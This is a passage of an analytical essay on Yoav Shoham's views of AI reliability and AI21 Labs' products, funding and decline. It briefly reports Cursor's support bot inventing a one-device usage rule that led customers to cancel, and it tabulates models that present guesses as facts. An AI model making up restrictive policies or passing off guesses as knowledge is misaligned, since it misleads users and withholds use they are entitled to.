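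Now suppose a checker catches four wrong results in five and never rejects a right one, and the system retries every rejected step until a result gets through. Out of 100 attempts at a step, 95 right results and one wrong one get through, and the system retries the other four. The step is therefore right 95 times out of 96, or 99% of the time, and a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. This takes only about 4% more attempts, plus the checks.

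These figures are illustrative, not measurements of Maestro. They depend most on the assumption that each retry has an independent chance of success. A model that has misread a question may well misread it again, and if a failed step fails every time, retrying doesn't help and the success rate stays at 60%. The checker is still useful in that case, because it stops about a third of the tasks before their errors do damage. Only about 7% then end with an unnoticed error, compared with 40% without a checker.

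It matters less if the checker rejects some right results. If it rejected one in ten, success over ten steps would fall only from 90% to 89%, although the system would need about 16% more attempts than steps instead of 4%. A checker that is itself a language model is a greater danger, because it may accept the same plausible mistakes. A calculator or a database doesn't have this weakness, but it can check only part of most tasks.

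The steps may not be independent either. Errors tend to cluster in difficult cases, so more tasks will finish without error than the formula predicts, and difficult tasks will fail more often.

### Jamba and benchmarks

Planning and checking require many calls to a language model, often with long documents attached, so it helps if each call is cheap. Jamba, the subject of the Practical AI episode *Mamba & Jamba* (2024), was built partly to lower that cost. The episode's chapter titles include enterprise uses, deciding value and the architecture of AI systems.

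Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jamba* how combining attention and Mamba layers saves memory. Attention layers, which transformers use, compare each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, each attention layer stores numbers for every token so far, so the store grows with the text. A Mamba layer instead updates a fixed-size summary with each token. The summary takes little memory but loses detail, and models built only from Mamba layers perform worse than transformers of similar size. Jamba has 4 attention layers and 28 Mamba layers. For a text of 256,000 tokens, its store takes up 4 gigabytes, compared with 32 for Mixtral, which has a similar number of parameters. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) reports a roughly tenfold saving over comparable models for the next generation.

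Shoham distrusts the benchmarks that developers use to rank models. His Eye on A.I. episode lists about six minutes on the challenges and criticisms of benchmarking. The Jamba paper, which he co-wrote, argues that benchmarks only partly reflect what matters in real use and encourage developers to game the tests for "vanity numbers". When Globes asked why Jamba wasn't at the top of the rankings, he replied that businesses don't give them much attention.

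This criticism is convenient for a company whose models don't lead. On the 13 benchmarks in the Jamba paper, Jamba beat Mixtral on four, tied on one and trailed on eight, by up to 5.5 points. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's stronger argument is that most benchmarks report an average, so two models that both score 90% look the same even if one makes near misses and the other makes absurd errors. They want developers to answer for ridiculous mistakes that users discover later, including ones that no test anticipated.

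### Agents

The Stanford Graduate School of Business webinar in February 2025 was about whether agents were meaningful progress or the latest hype. Shoham said that summer that they could be both. The topics listed for his July episode of This Week in Startups include the overuse of the word "agent" and agent-washing, which means marketing ordinary software or a plain chatbot as an agent.

In *OpenAI lit the spark, but real agents require more than hype*, published in CTech on July 22, Shoham complained that companies now use the word "agent" for almost any tool that uses AI or strings commands together. He wanted buyers to ask how independent a product is, what its limits are and who oversees it. He made much the same case in MIT Technology Review. In the opening of that article, which appears on Hospitality Net as *Don't let hype about AI agents get ahead of reality*, he called for clearer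 expectations but not necessarily a rigid standard.

His main example was Cursor, an AI programming assistant. Its automated support system told customers they couldn't use the software on more than one device. No such rule existed, and some users reported canceling their subscriptions. Checking the system's answers against the company's actual rules might have prevented this, but better labeling wouldn't have, because the system had made up the policy.

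Shoham never says exactly where a script ends and an agent begins. In the same CTech article he describes Maestro as an "enterprise agent system". The label may be fair, because Maestro plans tasks and uses tools, but his complaint would be more convincing if he gave a test that readers could apply to his own product.

People at larger companies had similar doubts about how well agents worked. In Fortune's *From OpenAI to Nvidia researchers agree AI agents have a long way* (August 2025), Sherwin Wu, who led engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, said that agents hadn't lived up to their promise and had barely changed his daily work. Ed Chi of Google DeepMind pointed to the gap between polished demonstrations and everyday use.

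Shoham also thinks agents from different companies will struggle to work together. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol gives them a common way to exchange messages, but he argues they also need a shared vocabulary and context. If one agent asks for the "total price" of a flight and another leaves out the baggage fee, both can follow the protocol and still misunderstand each other. Companies could prevent many of these misunderstandings by agreeing on what each term means.

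Conflicting interests are harder to fix. Shoham imagines an agent that plans a trip and asks a travel agency's agent for quotes. If the agency favors one airline, the traveler probably won't get the best deal, however well the two agents understand each other. He therefore wants contracts and incentives as well as protocols. This is one of his most original points about agents, and it draws more on game theory, his old field, than on anything specific to language models.

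Three months after his warning about hype, Shoham told an Israeli industry conference that AI would become "another employee", CTech reported. He described a future "hybrid organization" in which agents manage complex processes alongside people, and said it wasn't far off. His example was Zoom's assistant, which answers users and produces meeting transcripts. That is a weak example of an agent by the questions he had told buyers to ask in July, because a program can transcribe a meeting without deciding what to do next.

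The talk doesn't contradict the July article outright. He had already called the idea of digital coworkers exciting in the MIT Technology Review piece, and at the conference he warned again that unreliable models do more damage in multi-step tasks. But the word "employee" implies somebody who can take over a job, the kind of expectation he had been trying to lower. In April 2026 he told CTech that there was still no "fire-and-forget" assistant people could fully trust.

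## His claims compared with AI21's business record and with outside measurements

Fourteen months after launching Maestro, AI21 stopped selling its language models and laid off most of its staff. In March 2025, the month of the launch, Shoham told Globes that Jamba made almost no errors at the companies using it, that businesses pay little attention to model rankings, and that AI21 didn't need its rivals' billions. Those three claims can now be compared with what happened. His wider claims about the technology need other evidence, because a company can fail for reasons unrelated to its founder's view of AI, and he could be right about language models in general but wrong about his own.

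### Jamba's accuracy and its place in the rankings

Shoham told Globes that organizations using Jamba had come across "almost nothing bizarre". His example was One Zero, a digital bank that answers customers' questions automatically. One Zero is not an independent reference, because its founder, Amnon Shashua, was also AI21's co-founder and chairman, according to Contrary Research.

AI21's own test results are less flattering. Jamba Large 1.6 came out on March 6, 2025, according to Dataconomy's *Jamba 1.6 Large*, so it was the current version when Shoham praised the model. AI21 later compared it with version 1.7 on FACTS, which tests whether a model's answers stick to a supplied document. Version 1.6 scored 0.758, meaning about 24 in 100 answers failed, while version 1.7 scored 0.832, or about 17 failures in 100.

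A single unsupported claim can make an answer fail FACTS, and most such failures aren't bizarre. A bank's customers also ask a narrower range of questions than FACTS covers. Shoham may well have been right that clients saw little nonsense, but "almost zero errors" is a much stronger claim. In the same interview he said that models will always be inaccurate to some degree, which was his argument for buying Maestro.

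Shoham gave a better customer example in April 2026, when he told CTech about the French retailer Fnac. He said Fnac first used AI21's technology to write product descriptions and, once it trusted the results, also to generate thousands of replies to customers, for example about a faulty vacuum cleaner. Fnac presumably checked the quality before taking this step. But this is the seller's account, and it leaves out how much checking Fnac's employees still do.

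His claim about rankings is harder to test, because AI21 hasn't published what its buyers asked for. Opper's *Jamba 1.7 Large*, which uses data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks the model 426th out of 525. The list mixes old and new models, so a model from 2025 would slip down it anyway. Two individual scores matter more, because they concern work that AI21 sold Jamba for. The model scored 19% on reasoning over long texts and 14% on a simulation of customer service at a telephone company. Those scores could put off even a buyer who ignores rankings.

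AI21 failed to break into the market with its language models but had relative success with Maestro, according to Globes' *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 Labs* (April 2026). Maestro also works with competitors' models, so some customers may have agreed with Shoham that a model needs a system around it but preferred to use another company's model.

Maestro's advertised benefit is vague. It's designed to improve a model's accuracy by up to 50%, according to CTech's *Nvidia in advanced talks to acquire AI21 in $2-3 billion deal*. If this means 50% more right answers, the full gain is possible only for a model that is right at most two-thirds of the time on its own. The model in Shoham's favorite example is already right 95% of the time, so it couldn't improve that much. If the figure means half as many errors, that model would still be wrong 2.5% of the time.

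### Doing without billions

Shoham told Globes that AI21 had raised $336 million and that its technology didn't require its rivals' "wastefulness". The total matches the company's announcement in Intel Capital's *AI21 Completes $208 Million Oversubscribed Series C Round* (2023), which valued AI21 at $1.4 billion. Six weeks after the interview, *AI21 Labs raises $300M from Google and Nvidia* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and other articles reported that the two companies had invested another $300 million. That round never closed (CTech, *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round*, January 1, 2026).

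Published totals for AI21's funding have conflicted ever since. Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit*, from December 30, 2025, put the amount at almost $700 million. Two weeks later, Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* put it at no more than $336 million. CTech's April 2026 interview with Shoham gives about $600 million. On July 7, 2026, the Calcalist reporter Meir Orbach reported $336 million in CTech's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years* and $636 million in a Hebrew report on ynet, Orbach (2026), *After layoffs of more than 60% of employees*. The $300 million difference is the size of the round that never closed. The $336 million total is the most credible, because the company announced it and no later round is known to have closed.

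AI21 really was frugal, but frugality didn't make it competitive. Industry estimates in CTech's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* (May 2026) put its annual revenue below $50 million for several years. Cohere, which also sells to businesses, had raised more than $2 billion and was bringing in about $200 million a year. AI21 did rather well on the crude measure of annual revenue per dollar raised. At $50 million it would earn about 15 cents, compared with less than 10 for Cohere. But AI21's revenue had barely grown since 2023, and Globes reported that the company increasingly understood it couldn't go on alone in an industry that needs billions every year for processors and data centers.

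Flat revenue also fits poorly with Shoham's 2023 claim to VentureBeat that AI21 usually won when it competed with OpenAI for business customers. If AI21 did win most of those competitions, not many of them can have been for large contracts.

### Sale talks, layoffs and another new product

AI21 stopped developing Wordtune in April 2025, weeks after Shoham told Globes the company was working on its branding. CTech later called this a shutdown, but customers could still use the product. Startupim's *AI21 Labs News*, a digest of press reports, mentions seven layoffs and continued maintenance without new features. CostBench's *Wordtune Pricing Change* (2026) found paid plans still on sale in July 2026.

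On December 30, 2025, CTech reported advanced talks with Nvidia at a price of $2 billion to $3 billion. Nvidia's main interest appeared to be AI21's roughly 200 employees, at an implied $10 million to $15 million each. The company's responses were inconsistent:

- Goshen told employees that AI21 and Nvidia had both denied the report, but that AI21 was in talks with several parties, including Nvidia.
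- Shashua told Bloomberg in January that there were talks with Nvidia and others but nothing close to a deal, as quoted in CTech's *There are talks with Nvidia and others*.
- Days later AI21 said it had held no discussions with Nvidia about an acquisition.

Globes drew attention to the word "acquisition" in the last of these. Large technology companies had started hiring startups' staff and licensing their technology without buying the companies, and the denial didn't cover such a deal.

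In April, CTech's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* cited a report by The Information about a new potential buyer, Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out computing power for AI. Shoham told CTech that AI21's policy was not to comment on rumors and that "a sale is not what we are working toward". AI21 later confirmed that it had discussed an investment or a sale with Nebius. Shoham's answer may have accurately described the company's aim, but it gave readers little idea of what was going on. He also declined to comment when the interviewer suggested that AI21 still wasn't profitable.

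On May 18, 2026, AI21 told employees it was cutting its staff from about 180 to 70. Its talks with Nebius had ended in a commercial partnership instead of a sale, according to CTech's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*. AI21 also stopped selling its models, including Jamba, separately because they were "not a sufficient source of income on their own", it said in a statement quoted in Globes' *Shashua's AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees*.

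Globes reported that AI21's remaining staff would keep improving its language models' algorithms, but CTech reported that the company was halting development of Jamba. CTech's sources also said that Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for the engineering team and that many of the engineers would move there. AI21 denied that anyone had bought the company. It announced Maestro contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, but Nebius was one of the customers. If CTech's sources are right, Nebius's share of that money is better evidence of demand for AI21's engineers than for its software.

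AI21 now sells Maestro mainly as a tool for tuning agents. The software predicts the cost and chance of success of each combination of models, tools and checks, then runs simulations to find the best one. Suppose one setup costs 2 cents per task and is right 85% of the time, while another, with a stronger model and a check, costs 10 cents and is right 97% of the time. If a mistake costs the business a dollar, the expected totals are 17 and 13 cents per task, so the second setup is better. If a mistake costs 20 cents, the totals are 5 and 10.6 cents, so the cheaper setup is better. With five steps and ten possible models for each, there are 100,000 combinations, too many to try by hand.

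Maestro is a sensible product for someone who thinks businesses should decide how to use AI based on the cost of errors. But it only works if it predicts success rates accurately, and rare, expensive mistakes are the hardest to predict because even a large trial contains few of them.

When CTech asked in April about tensions between the founders, Shoham replied that Shashua was very different from him and had other commitments. In July, Shashua told AI21 that he intended to leave the company and its board. Globes published an interview with Shoham and Goshen, the two remaining founders, in Hebrew on November 5. Gilad's summary mentions the four changes of business focus, the layoffs and a new product that Nvidia has embraced. Nvidia's support is encouraging for AI21, but Nvidia is also an investor, so sales to unconnected customers would be more convincing.

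The layoffs are poor evidence against Shoham's view of language models. CTech gave other explanations for the company's decline, including too many product lines, high running costs and a small home market. AI21 partly blamed the war in Israel for its difficulty raising money.

### How often the best models are wrong

By late 2026 the leading models were far more capable than the ones Shoham had criticized in 2021 or even early 2025, so testing his reliability argument requires current figures. Some of the most useful come from Artificial Analysis, whose *AA-Omniscience* test (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 economically relevant topics. It measures a model's factual recall and its ability to recognize gaps in its knowledge.

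The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of admitting that it doesn't know when it can't answer a question correctly. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis (November 2026), *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the other rates in the table come from Artificial Analysis (October 2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The last two columns show what each rate would mean if every model knew the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, an assumption made only for illustration.

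| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | 23.6 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | 20 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 4.4 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1.6 | 3% |

These rates support Shoham's warning that a leading model may still present guesses as facts. They are also evidence that the problem is worse in some language models than in others, because the best model in the table guesses about a fifteenth as often as the worst. The model itself can evidently provide some of what he wants from a surrounding system.

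The questions test what a model can answer from its training alone, but a business would normally let it look things up, so the model's error rate on customer inquiries could be much lower. The test also treats all wrong answers alike, so it doesn't measure how many are the ridiculous kind that worry Shoham most.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that some model had gotten wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 86%.

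The drop of at least 10 points means that these models get many easy questions right on some tries and wrong on others, since repeating the questions wouldn't lower the score of a model that always failed the same 3%. If its errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get five tries in a row right 86% of the time. This inconsistency is close to Shoham's complaint in the Amdocs podcast that users don't know what they're going to get. It also supports his criticism of benchmarks, since Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary ones measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

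Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text. The result is therefore less worrying for a company that uses AI to read contracts than for one that uses it to inspect photographs of damaged cars. Because every question came from one that some model had already answered incorrectly, the 86% figure doesn't estimate how these models do on everyday work.

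### Cost and profit

Shoham's point that every call to a language model costs money still holds. But Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent a question.

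This weakens his cost argument wherever an older level of performance is good enough. An agent that makes 20 calls costs 20 times as much as a single answer, but at Epoch AI's rate of price decline, 20 calls would cost in about 14 months what one costs now. The argument is stronger for companies that always want the newest model, or that respond to lower prices by giving agents longer tasks. Their bills can rise even though each unit of work gets cheaper.

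Cheaper and better models haven't yet led more companies to report higher profits. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Shoham was right that a gap remained between interest in AI and results. This figure doesn't yet support his April 2026 forecast that the gap between investment and successful launches would narrow, but the survey came only four months later and measures profit, not launches.

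McKinsey's 37% is compatible with his statistic that 95% of AI projects fail. If each project has an independent 5% chance of success, a company with nine projects has a 37% chance that at least one succeeds. McKinsey's figure doesn't show why the other companies see no effect on profit. Unreliable output is one possible reason, but so are high costs, badly chosen projects and employees who don't use what the company has bought.

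### The Riemann hypothesis and external checks

The strongest example yet of external checking came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

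A strict checker makes even an unreliable source of ideas useful. Suppose only one attempt in 100 at a difficult step is correct. If the attempts are independent and the checker never accepts a wrong one, 500 attempts will produce at least one correct step more than 99% of the time. The wrong attempts only waste computing time. Shoham told CTech in April that stronger validation would lead to more trust in AI systems. With such a checker, mathematicians could accept an enormous proof without trusting the model that helped write it.

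Most businesses have no equivalent of Lean. No program can confirm with the same certainty that a summary of a lawsuit is fair. Shashua made a related point to Globes later that month, saying, according to Gilad's summary, that the lack of absolute verification is keeping the revolution in mathematics from spreading to software, physics and chemistry for now. Globes published an English version on December 2 as *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026). Shashua runs a competing AI startup, doubleAI, and is much more excited than Shoham about what comes next, but the two former partners agree that verification is important.

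The proof counts much more against Shoham's 2025 remark to Globes that AI can be "as dumb as a rock". However, he was talking about AI's worst mistakes, and a model that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis may still make basic errors, such as inventing a refund policy. Shoham never said that language models can only do shallow work, but the proof is a clear counterexample for anyone who took him to mean that. In 2025 he called it an open question whether machines can compete with people, and the proof makes that question much less open in mathematics.
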